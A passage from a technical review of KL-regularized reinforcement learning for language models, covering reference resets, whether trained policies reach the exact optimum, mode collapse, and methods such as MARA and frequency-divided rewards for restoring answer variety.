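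Running T exact rounds at β therefore gives the same policy as one round at β/T. For example, with a reference success rate of 0.1 and β = 0.5, the first round raises the success rate to 0.45 and the second to 0.86. A single round at β = 0.25 also gives 0.86. If β varies between rounds, 1/β for the equivalent single round is the sum of the 1/β values for each round.

The same addition applies when the reward changes. Exact rounds on two rewards give the same result in either order if the reference moves with the policy, but a second round that keeps π₀ as the reference erases the effect of the first. A laboratory that trains first for harmlessness and then for coding skill would lose the harmlessness training on any prompt used in both stages, unless it moved the reference or included both rewards in the second stage.

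This law holds only for the exponential form. Suppose A and B start with equal probability, the first round gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the second round does the reverse, and β = 1. Under the textbook objective, the two rounds cancel and the policy returns to an even split. With k3 in the loss, the first round raises A's probability to 0.71, and the second leaves B's at 0.54. Reversing the rounds would leave A's at 0.54, so the order matters even when each round reaches its optimum exactly.

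With repeated resets, β/T approaches zero as T grows, so the policy approaches the optimum of the reward alone. An exact round is identical to one unpenalized natural-gradient step of size 1/β, so a series of exact rounds preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the frozen reference with a moving average that follows the policy. The policy and this reference can settle only where they agree, and the penalty is zero there. The penalty can therefore slow the policy's movement, but it doesn't limit how far the policy eventually goes.

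### Errors in the next reference

In practice, rounds end before they reach their optimum, and the next round uses the result as its reference. Suppose a round raises the log-odds between two equally correct answers by 0.1, although the target would leave them unchanged. The penalty would eventually remove this error if the reference stayed fixed, but after a reset the error is part of the reference and the penalty preserves it. Fifty errors of this size in the same direction add up to 5 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 150. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 0.7 nats, a factor of two. The ordinary gradient consistently favours the more common answer, so a build-up of errors in the same direction is a realistic danger.

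Zhang and Zhang bound the effect of such errors on reward. The average policy over T rounds falls short of best-of-K sampling from the initial model by at most β·log(K)/T plus a term that grows with the square root of the average training loss. With β = 0.01, K = 32 and 50 rounds, the first term is only 0.0007, so the bound depends almost entirely on the training loss. Their guarantee for the final policy multiplies fitting errors by a factor that grows with T², so keeping the same guarantee over ten times as many rounds requires far more accurate training in each.

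The final-policy guarantee also requires β to be at least 2H + 1, where H is the maximum answer length in tokens. For 1,000-token answers, β would have to be at least 2,001, but the experiments used 0.01. The theorem shows that approximate rounds can still make progress, but it doesn't explain the experimental results.

### Why resets helped in one experiment

Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics for 8,000 updates with three methods. One was their own, Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO), which has the textbook target, as AGRO does. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks, averaging 32 attempts per problem. Before this training, the model scored 19.24%.

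| Method, β = 0.01 | Fixed reference | Reset every 320 updates | Reset every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGPO | 32.96 | 44.96 | 46.58 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 43.86 | 45.07 |
| GRPO | 42.64 | 42.48 | 42.40 |

Resets improved GGPO by 13.6 points, from 32.96 to 46.58, and hardly affected GRPO. The 32.96 comes from a single run, but the 46.58 is an average of three runs that varied by only about 0.2 points.

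By the composition law, resets lower the effective β and so raise the target policy's success rate. This could explain why they help, but the target's success rate on training problems was already very high with a fixed reference. At β = 0.01, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by e¹⁰⁰, so it almost always solves a training problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, it raises a 1% success rate to 99.6%, yet GGPO scored 30.98% with a fixed reference and 45.50% with resets. The formula doesn't determine these scores, because the benchmarks use different problems from training, but such low accuracy suggests that the fixed-reference runs ended far from their target.

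GGPO's update rule suggests a different explanation. Each answer in a group has a weight proportional to exp(r/β)·π₀(y)/π(y), and answers with above-average weight become more probable. Correct answers all have the same reward factor, so those that have gained least since the last reset get the largest weights. If four of eight answers are correct, one of them becomes less probable once its log-ratio to the reference is about 0.85 above that of the other three. The target keeps correct answers at their reference odds, so it requires this correction. Training therefore sometimes makes correct answers less probable, and lowering β doesn't weaken the effect.

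With a fixed reference, the average log-ratio of a sampled answer reached 6.0 nats late in training, compared with 0.6 with resets, so there was much more room for such corrections. In a further experiment that supports this account, Zhang and Zhang removed the reference from the weights altogether. GGPO then scored 45.12%, far better than with a fixed reference and only slightly worse than with resets, which suggests that most of the benefit of resets came from removing an outdated reference. Trying to match the exact target can therefore reduce accuracy in a run of limited length.

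GRPO's insensitivity fits too. Its reference affects only an added penalty, which at β = 0.01 is weak compared with the normalized reward.

### Changing rewards and coefficients

Some RLHF projects collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model during training. Each new reward model defines a new target. If the reference stays fixed, only the last reward model matters at the optimum. But the policy's earlier answers determined which comparisons that model learned from, so two runs can end with different reward models, and therefore different targets, even if both optimize perfectly.

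Adjusting β during training is less disruptive if the aim is to hold the divergence from π₀ at a chosen value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. With a fixed reward and reference, the target's divergence rises whenever β falls, so each attainable divergence corresponds to one β and one target. In the three-answer example, a divergence of 0.25 nats corresponds to β = 1, and a converged run would end at the target for that β whatever values β took along the way. A schedule that lowers β over time also has a single final target, set by the last value, but the policy can keep up with the changing target only if β falls slowly enough.

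## Have trained models been found at the predicted optimum?

Small networks trained with a strong enough KL penalty almost exactly preserve the odds between equally rewarded answers, as the optimum requires. Language models also preserved them in one controlled experiment, but with a weaker penalty they reached the required odds only long after their reward had stopped rising. Without the penalty, neither kind of model preserved the odds. These results come from simple tasks in which researchers know which answers earn the same reward. For ordinary training tasks, the evidence is mostly benchmark scores, which are a poor measure of how far a policy is from its target.

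### What the log-odds test can detect

The test compares the odds between equally rewarded answers before and after training, since the optimum would leave them unchanged. Passing the test doesn't by itself show that a model has reached the optimum, because an untrained model also passes perfectly.

With a right-or-wrong reward, adding the success rate completes the test. Let u be the trained policy's success rate and s the target's. The divergence from the target then splits into three parts:

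KL(π‖π*) = [u·log(u/s) + (1 − u)·log((1 − u)/(1 − s))] + u·D₁ + (1 − u)·D₀

D₁ is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy on correct answers only, and D₀ is the same divergence on wrong answers only. The log-odds test checks whether D₁ and D₀ are zero. If they are, the two policies differ only in their success rates. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* proves the corresponding result for the forward KL divergence.

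In the earlier example with two correct answers, the ordinary gradient reached 99% accuracy with odds of 24 to 1 between those answers, compared with 3 to 1 under the reference policy. When we compare the trained policy with the target that has the same accuracy, the term in square brackets is zero, so the whole divergence of 0.16 nats comes from D₁. Measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish these two policies.

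### Estimating the distance by sampling

A learned reward rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so the log-odds test may have nothing to compare. The alternative is to estimate the divergence itself by rearranging the identity derived earlier:

KL(π‖π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

We can estimate J(π) from the trained policy's own samples. If two policies have the same target, the one with the higher J is closer to it, but measuring how close either one is also requires log Z. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a second model by raising a lower bound on log Z. Using a lower bound in place of log Z is risky because it makes every policy look closer to the target than it is.

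*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) showed how to bound log Z from both sides. Suppose we draw K answers from some distribution q and give each the weight π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). Each weight has expected value Z, but the logarithm of the average of the K weights tends to be too low. If we replace one of the K answers with an exact sample from the target, the logarithm tends to be too high. When the two bounds are close, we know log Z accurately.

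The one-in-a-billion example shows why the upper bound matters. At β = 0.04, log Z is 4.3. A thousand samples from the reference policy almost always miss the correct answer, so the lower bound is about 0, as if the untrained policy were already optimal. Including an exact sample from the target, which is nearly always the correct answer, gives an upper bound of about 18. The wide gap between the bounds leaves log Z uncertain, but it shows that the estimate is unreliable.

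The bounds become loose for long answers, so Zhao and colleagues build many answers in parallel, one token at a time, discarding unpromising prefixes and copying promising ones. They identify the promising ones by training a "twist" function to estimate Z(s), the average weight of the completions of a prefix s. They also need at least one exact sample from the target. For the filtered model, any correct answer sampled from the reference policy is an exact sample. For other targets, rejection sampling can supply one if the reference policy produces acceptable answers often enough.

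Given samples from the target, one can also estimate the forward divergence, KL(π*‖π). Zhao and colleagues recommend it for checking whether PPO has dropped answers that the target includes, because the reverse divergence averages only over answers the policy still gives.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to rare bad outputs. In one experiment, a small language model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. PPO and a simpler policy gradient method reduced this probability quickly at first but not much further, because they soon stopped sampling such completions. A method that searched for low-reward completions reduced it far more. All the methods earned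 almost the same average reward, so average reward can hide large differences in the probability of rare outputs.

### Small worlds with known odds

The most direct test of the optimum is in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, in which Li and colleagues trained small networks on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose hidden state changes over time and produces visible tokens. Their main process has six tokens, in three classes of two, and a hidden state with two independent parts. The task part stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time, and the class of the visible token usually reveals it. The nuisance part influences which of the two tokens in that class appears.

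After each marker, the network chooses a token. The reward depends only on whether the token's class matches the current task state, so the two tokens in a class always have the same expected reward. The reference policy still gives one of them a higher probability, because recent tokens carry information about the nuisance part. If its probabilities for the two tokens are in the ratio 4 to 1 after one history and 1 to 4 after another, the target must have the same ratios at every β.

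Li and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the trained policy's log-odds to the reference policy's across many histories. At the exact target, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope above 1 means training has exaggerated the reference policy's preferences. A slope near 0 means the trained policy's preference within a class no longer depends on the history.

The main experiments used four-layer transformers, pretrained until their predictions were almost optimal and then trained on the reward for 5,000 steps. When β was 0.04 or higher, all the methods nearly preserved the odds.

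| Method | Slope |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.996 to 1.004 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.996 to 1.004 |
| GRPO | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 to 1.02 |

In other worlds and with recurrent networks, the exact gradient and GRPO stayed between 0.93 and 1.02, while DPO ranged from 0.86 to 1.13.

GRPO's good result fits the earlier finding that its stationary policies differ from the target but preserve the odds between equally rewarded answers. Li and colleagues also computed the KL penalty exactly, which avoids the gradient errors of the usual sampled estimate.

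An experiment to test a prediction that depends on β allowed only one token per class, so that no two choices had to earn the same reward. In this case, the formula predicts how strongly the network's choice should depend on the nuisance part. The predicted values were 0.008, 0.070 and 0.154 at β = 0.04, 0.3 and 1, and the trained networks gave 0.009, 0.070 and 0.154.

The networks did fall short of the target in their odds of the better class over the worse one. In the target these odds grow as β shrinks, so the nuisance part should account for a smaller share of the variation in log-probabilities, about 0.003 at β = 0.04 and 0.000002 at β = 0.001. In the trained networks this share levelled off near 0.01, the value the formula gives at β ≈ 0.07, because the odds stopped growing once the reward stopped rising. At smaller β, a network can therefore have the right odds between equally good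 tokens while its odds of good tokens over bad ones are too low.

Under GRPO, the networks kept the reference policy's preferences when β was above a threshold between 0.003 and 0.02, and lost them when it was below. The two GRPO-era coefficients mentioned earlier, 0.04 and 0.001, lie on either side of this threshold. The optimum preserves the odds at any positive β, so the threshold may partly reflect the length of the runs.

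### How shared weights cause collapse

Without the penalty, the small transformers collapsed each class onto a single token, regardless of the history. The slope rose at first, then fell to 0.43 under GRPO and 0.12 under the exact gradient. Li and colleagues had predicted that it would rise above 1, because when each history has its own parameters, the ordinary gradient amplifies whichever token that history already favours.

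They attribute the reversal to shared weights. Suppose half the histories favour token A and half favour token B. If each history had its own parameters, A would become more probable in one half and B in the other. In a network, an update that makes A more probable after one history also makes it more probable after others. The effects of the two halves nearly cancel at first, but the network is never perfectly symmetric. Once A has a small lead, more histories favour it, the next updates push harder toward A, and the lead grows exponentially until the reward levels off. In the main world, this collective effect initially grew about 10,000 times as fast as the separate effects.

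Two further experiments support this account. When only the output layer was trained, with the shared layers frozen, the model did not collapse within 5,000 steps. Training with the exact gradient caused an even more complete collapse than GRPO did, so sampling noise can't be the cause.

Shared weights also help the penalty undo a collapse. In the table of answers analysed earlier, the penalty has almost no effect on a token whose probability is close to zero. In a network, a token that has collapsed after some histories still has a reasonable probability after others where the reference policy strongly favoured it. The penalty acts strongly there, and the resulting updates also restore the token where it had collapsed. Even a weak penalty may therefore repair a collapse much sooner than it would in the table.

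The random seed made little difference. Li and colleagues repeated the unpenalized training with eight seeds, three pretrained networks and two methods (GRPO and the exact gradient), and all 48 runs collapsed. In 17 of the 18 combinations of pretrained network, class and method, all eight seeds led to the same token. That token matched the reference policy's average preference in only five of nine cases. Twelve comparison runs with β = 0.04 ended with slopes between 0.96 and 1.00.

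The final slope depended more on the pretrained network than on the seed. In two other worlds, where the collective and separate effects grow at similar rates, the slope varied by at most 0.26 between seeds of the same pretrained network. Between pretrained networks, it ranged from 1.09 to 2.04 in one world and from 0.66 to 1.38 in the other. All these networks predicted text almost optimally before reinforcement learning, so their output distributions were nearly identical. The differences came from how each network represented the same predictions internally, so an auditor who could only sample from the starting model could not have predicted them.

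### Language models overshoot and return

Li and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models read a long stream of letters from the main world and had to infer its structure from context. The GRPO reward depended only on the class of the chosen letter, and the reference policy was each model's own next-letter distribution.

| β | Slope during training |
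|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | Overshoots, then returns to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps |
| 0.04 | Overshoots to between 6 and 9, then returns between steps 4,000 and 10,000 in the one run they continued |
| 0 | Rises to between 10 and 20 |

A slope of 10 is a large distortion, turning a 60% to 40% preference for one letter in the reference policy into a preference of about 58 to 1 in the trained policy. One unpenalized run continued for 5,000 steps, about 17 times as long as the reward took to level off, and its slope was still rising slowly, from 15.0 to 17.4. At β = 0.04, a developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would probably get exaggerated preferences, even though a much longer run would have removed most of the distortion.

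The small transformers collapsed onto one letter regardless of history, but the language models never did. Li and colleagues suggest that training amplified a calculation the language models already performed in context. Neither training length nor the choice between updating small adapters and updating whole layers explains the difference, and Li and colleagues leave its cause open.

The language-model experiment also differs greatly from ordinary post-training. It tests one family of models on artificial streams of letters. Each decision is a single token that doesn't influence what comes next, whereas in a long solution every token affects the choices that follow. Li and colleagues note that no one has measured the size of these effects on natural tasks.

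Slow convergence also gives training more time to break down. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward in a fully on-policy GRPO run on an arithmetic game with β = 0.001 crashed to zero around step 900. A policy that earns no reward has J ≤ 0, so if the untrained model sometimes succeeded, the run ended farther from the textbook target than it began. The proposed explanation is that the penalty limits average drift but doesn't prevent individual samples from causing very large updates. The experiment tried only this coefficient. In a related method that collapsed within 120 to 180 steps, a sufficiently strong penalty did stabilize training.

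### Does training find the nearest solution by itself?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training stays close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. They say it converges to the policy that solves the task with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. With a right-or-wrong reward and no limits on the policy, this policy is the starting model filtered to keep only correct answers.

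"RL's Razor" reports experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model trained to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, it preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did. Forgetting followed the forward divergence KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models.

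To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed relatively close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning and a method that compared fixed good and bad answers moved further from it at the same accuracy. Whether the training answers came from the model itself therefore mattered more than whether the method also learned from wrong answers.

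Their theorem treats policy-gradient training as repeatedly conditioning the current policy on being correct, then fitting the network to the result. It assumes a right-or-wrong reward and an exponential family of policies, in which log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalizing term. The family must also be able to reach perfect accuracy, at least in the limit. If every fit is exact, or if the errors across all fits have a finite sum, training converges to the nearest perfect policy.

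Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't complete these fits. In the example with two correct answers, one complete fit gives the filtered model, but a single small gradient step favours the more common answer. Finishing the fit would correct this distortion, but the learner draws new samples after each step, so the next fit starts from the distorted odds.

The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the errors to have a finite sum. Late in training, the error of each unfinished fit is about equal to the policy's error rate, which falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the sum of the errors is too. Shenfeld and colleagues give a different caveat, that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence. They present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

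One experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning does not reach the perfect policy nearest to the starting network. A small network labeled images of digits, and any label with the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct. The researchers calculated the nearest perfect policy for each image and taught it to the network with supervised training. This preserved more of the network's earlier skill at recognizing clothing than reinforcement learning did. They also found that training another network on a reinforcement-learned model's outputs reproduced that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, and concluded that forgetting depends on the learned distribution, not the training method. If so, reinforcement learning must have reached a different distribution from the nearest one.

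Li and colleagues dispute only the claim that unpenalized training selects the nearest solution. Their results are compatible with the weaker claim that on-policy training stays closer to the starting model than supervised training often does. The example with two correct answers shows how on-policy training can stay closer without selecting the nearest solution. The table compares policies with 1% errors.

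| Policy | KL divergence from the reference policy in nats |
|---|---|
| Nearest policy with this accuracy | 0.86 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.02 |
| Supervised training on the common correct answer only | 1.14 |
| Supervised training on the rarer correct answer only | 2.23 |

The policy gradient moves the policy less than either kind of supervised training, but it still distorts the odds between the correct answers, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that those odds are preserved. Li and colleagues observed this in their networks, where unpenalized runs had lost more of the reference policy's preferences within each class than penalized runs at the same divergence from it (0.38 nats).

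### Runs that differ only in their seed

If training reached a unique target, changing the random seed would not change the final policy on the training prompts. The seed usually controls the order of the prompts and the answers that the model samples. Several studies from 2026 repeated their training with three seeds and found only small differences in benchmark scores:

- *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.44 percentage points for GRPO with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.
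- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points on programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, and at most 0.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one.
- *MLToolBench* (2026) found a standard deviation of 1.0 point for a 35-billion-parameter agent rewarded only for its final results.
- *WinDOM* (2026) started three GRPO runs from identical weights and evaluated them without randomness. Their accuracy at locating items on a screen differed by at most 0.9 points.

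Some of this variation may come from the evaluations themselves. Lambert cites data from the Olmo 3 project, in which repeated evaluations of the same model had average standard deviations from 0.16 to 1.48 points, depending on the benchmark. Lambert still recommends running several training seeds with the best settings, because a developer can keep an unusually good run. A released model may therefore be better than most models trained with the same recipe.

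Similar scores are weak evidence that training has reached its target. Li and colleagues' collapsed networks agreed closely across seeds but were far from the reference policy's odds.

Training runs with different seeds can also perform similarly on the rewarded task but differ in other behaviour. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. To test whether the model's written reasoning influenced its decision, the study either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler, and counted how often the decision changed. In the original model, filler changed the decision 12.6 percentage points more often than truncation did, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered.

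After GRPO training with a reward for correct decisions, this difference was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points for three seeds. With an added bonus for depending on the reasoning, it was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. Any single pair of runs could have given a misleading comparison of the two rewards, so Mendi and Bent recommend treating the training run, not the test question, as the unit of evidence. The measurement also puts the model in situations it would almost never create itself, such as making a decision after a passage of filler. Two runs could therefore differ greatly in those situations and still be almost equally close to the target.

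## Is lost variety the optimum or a failure to reach it?

After reinforcement learning, language models often give less varied answers, and some solve fewer problems than before when allowed many attempts at each. With right-or-wrong rewards, the exact optimum can't cause a model to solve fewer of the training problems this way, so a drop there means training didn't reach the optimum. With graded rewards, the optimum itself can put nearly all its probability on one answer. Most measurements, however, use prompts outside the training set, where the formula for the optimum makes no prediction.

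### Success in many attempts

The best-known measurements come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Untrained models also overtook two trained versions that had led by close to 30 points with a single attempt.

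A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to school-level problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so luck explains little of the success on these problems.

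Other experiments give mixed results on how general the loss is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained two models on mathematics with GRPO and tested them on seven benchmarks, allowing 8 to 64 attempts per problem. Average success fell from 55.1% to 51.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rose from 65.4% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even the Qwen model solved fewer problems on the two hardest benchmarks, which came from two years of the AIME competition, but the drop was only two problems out of 30 on each.

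*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts per problem for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of its ability, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. The result shows that training need not reduce success at 256 attempts, but the teacher supplies information that ordinary training lacks.

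### What the exact target allows

Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt with probability p, between 0 and 1. The target multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so its success rate s is higher than p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which rises with s. This chance therefore can't be lower under the target than under the reference policy on any training prompt, for any k or any β above zero.

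The target multiplies the probability of every correct answer by s/p, which is greater than 1. Each correct answer is therefore more likely to appear in k attempts, and the expected number of different correct answers also rises.

For example, suppose a prompt has a common correct answer with probability 10%, a rare correct answer with probability 0.1%, and 899 wrong answers with probability 0.1% each. The table compares the reference policy with two trained policies that each give a wrong answer 1% of the time. The last column gives the chance that 256 attempts include the rare correct answer.

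| Policy | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Entropy in nats | Rare answer found in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 0.1% | 6.45 | 23% |
| Exact target | 98% | 0.98% | 0.18 | 92% |
| Ordinary gradient, no penalty | 99% | 0.001% | 0.12 | 0.3% |

Entropy falls steeply in both trained policies because the wrong answers have nearly disappeared, so a fall in entropy is poor evidence that training has missed its target. The two policies have similar accuracy and entropy, but the target makes the rare answer easier to find, while the ordinary gradient almost eliminates it.

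The argument still works without a KL penalty, although there is then no single optimal policy. Every optimal policy succeeds on every attempt at any prompt that has a correct answer, so its success rate in k attempts is 100%, which can't be lower than before training.

### Losses on training prompts

Yue and colleagues trained a model without a KL penalty on 2,000 competition problems and measured its success on those same problems. Single-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success in 256 attempts fell steadily. An exact optimum could not produce this fall, because an optimal policy would solve every one of these problems on the first attempt. The single-attempt rate was also far below that optimum.

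The network's shared weights may explain part of the lost variety. The objective rewards success on a single attempt, so reducing a problem's success rate from 1% to zero lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, but it lowers the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 92% to zero. If the network can't do well on every problem at once, giving up 80 such problems to raise another from 10% to 95% would increase the total reward. The accuracy charts by Yue and colleagues fit this trade-off: on Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number that were never solved. A policy that makes this trade-off might be the best one the network can represent, although it is not the exact target.

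Two further results don't fit a simple explanation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed the success rate in one attempt but greatly lowered it in 128 attempts. The formula doesn't explain why a penalty would do this. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's recovered only a little of the success lost in training. This is less surprising, since more randomness also makes wrong answers more likely and doesn't necessarily restore the original odds between correct ones.

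GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one run of ordinary KL-regularized training ended with the model giving a single number. In most runs that number was 1, which the starting model already produced more often.

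The exact target keeps the odds of 1 versus 2 the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Runs that settled on different numbers therefore can't all have reached it. The ordinary gradient would produce the preference for 1, since it amplifies the more common of two equally rewarded answers. The runs that settled on 2 need another explanation, such as lucky early samples or the effects of shared weights.

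### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that loss of variety is usually built into the objective and would happen even with perfect optimization. They give two reasons, one for unequal rewards and one for equal rewards.

In the target distribution, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose ten stories are equally likely under the reference policy, nine with a reward of 0.9 and one with a reward of 1. The target gives the best story a probability of 23% at β = 0.1 and 94% at β = 0.02. At β = 0.001, the best story is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as any other. If the scores come from a reward model, the difference of 0.1 may be only noise.

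The penalty coefficient also determines whether the target favours a better answer or a more familiar one. Two answers are equally likely under the target when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β·log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂))

In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and another, about seven times rarer under the reference policy, had a reward of 1. The equation predicts that the policy's preference switches between the two groups at β ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common answers at β = 0.15 and the rare ones at β = 0.10.

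*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that KL regularization prevents collapse, because the target gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy does. This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice either.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is weaker when rewards are equal. They call a target varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The target in the table fails this test because one correct answer is 100 times as likely as the other. But the reference policy had the same imbalance, so the objective neither adds nor removes variety among correct answers. Their account can therefore explain why a model trained on graded scores settles on one style of story, but not why a model trained on right-or-wrong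 rewards loses solutions it used to find.

### Changing the target

If the target is too narrow, developers can change the reward. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first picks out all sampled answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. Among these it chooses as its anchor z the one most probable under the reference policy. Each good answer y then receives the reward

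r(z) + β·log(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

Rare good answers thus get a bonus. With this reward, the formula for the target gives every good answer the same weight, π₀(z)·exp(r(z)/β). In the example with correct answers at 10% and 0.1%, the bonus is 4.6β, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

In the random-number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and earned as much reward as ordinary training. On creative questions scored by a reward model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA averaged 4.14 or 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the form of the KL penalty. The same model averaged 4.01 before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with the two ordinary methods. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary training had hardly reduced variety on this task, which left little to restore. A separate measure, based on differences in meaning, showed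 no improvement from MARA. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another.

The bonus is proportional to β, so it works as slowly as the KL penalty. MARA's exact target could also be undesirable for long texts. Suppose the reference policy gives a sensible correct answer a probability of 10%, and a million bizarre but correct versions a combined probability of 0.1%. The filtered model gives the sensible answer a probability of about 99%, while MARA's exact target gives it about one in a million. Real training is unlikely to go that far because it would sample few of the bizarre versions. MARA may therefore work well on long texts partly because it doesn't reach its target.

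Developers can avoid this problem by specifying how often they want each kind of answer. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains models toward a chosen distribution over categories, which can be even or uneven. For uneven distributions, models trained with objectives based on KL divergence or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence matched the target more closely than those trained with an objective based on squared differences.

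### Correcting for popularity

Sinha and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the expected-reward objective itself, whose ordinary gradient favours answers that are already common. One of their experiments distinguishes this explanation from the possibility that the optimum itself lacks variety. An agent moves through a grid to one of two equally rewarded exits, A with 35 possible paths and B with seven. A policy spread evenly over the paths would reach B one time in six. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both exits early in training but ended up choosing A almost every time.

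Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. In the grid, this kept the two exits about equally common. They also measured the percentage of valid solutions that the trained model found on problems with many of them.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of experiments | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
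| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These are much larger gains than MARA's, but the method depends on recognizing when two answers are the same. If every text in a group counts as a different outcome, all the frequencies are equal, so the correction multiplies every reward by the same number and GRPO's normalization cancels it. Results also varied irregularly with group size. At one setting, the recovery rate for causal graphs was 17.6% with four answers per group, 43.9% with 16 and 25.6% with 32.

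The method changes the target of training as well as how training reaches it. Without a KL penalty, the target is a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and 99 others earn 0.1 each, the best answer has a target probability of about 9%. This suits problems with many equally valid solutions better than problems with many mediocre ones.

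Sinha and colleagues also report large gains on the two molecule tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues used, but the set-ups differ too much to compare the results. On the second task, the same baseline method found 5,433 molecules above the threshold in one paper but only a single molecule in the other, which allowed 5,000 reward evaluations.

### Changing the direction of the divergence

A third explanation is that variety is lost because of reverse KL, which penalizes wrong answers heavily and missing correct ones lightly. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered model is a good target and that variety disappears because training approximates it with the wrong divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the loss to reverse KL, arguing that it reinforces the first successful answer found. But dependence on the first success comes from sampling and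 the path of training, not from the divergence.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction of the KL divergence matters only if the policy can't match the target. Reverse KL can therefore explain lost variety only if the network is too limited to match the target, as in Dymetman's toy experiment, or if the run stops early. The explanation also applies less directly to the many runs without a KL penalty, because they have no unique target for reverse KL to approximate.

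Kruszewski and colleagues change the divergence with a setting α that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Up to a scale factor, an answer's reward is

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

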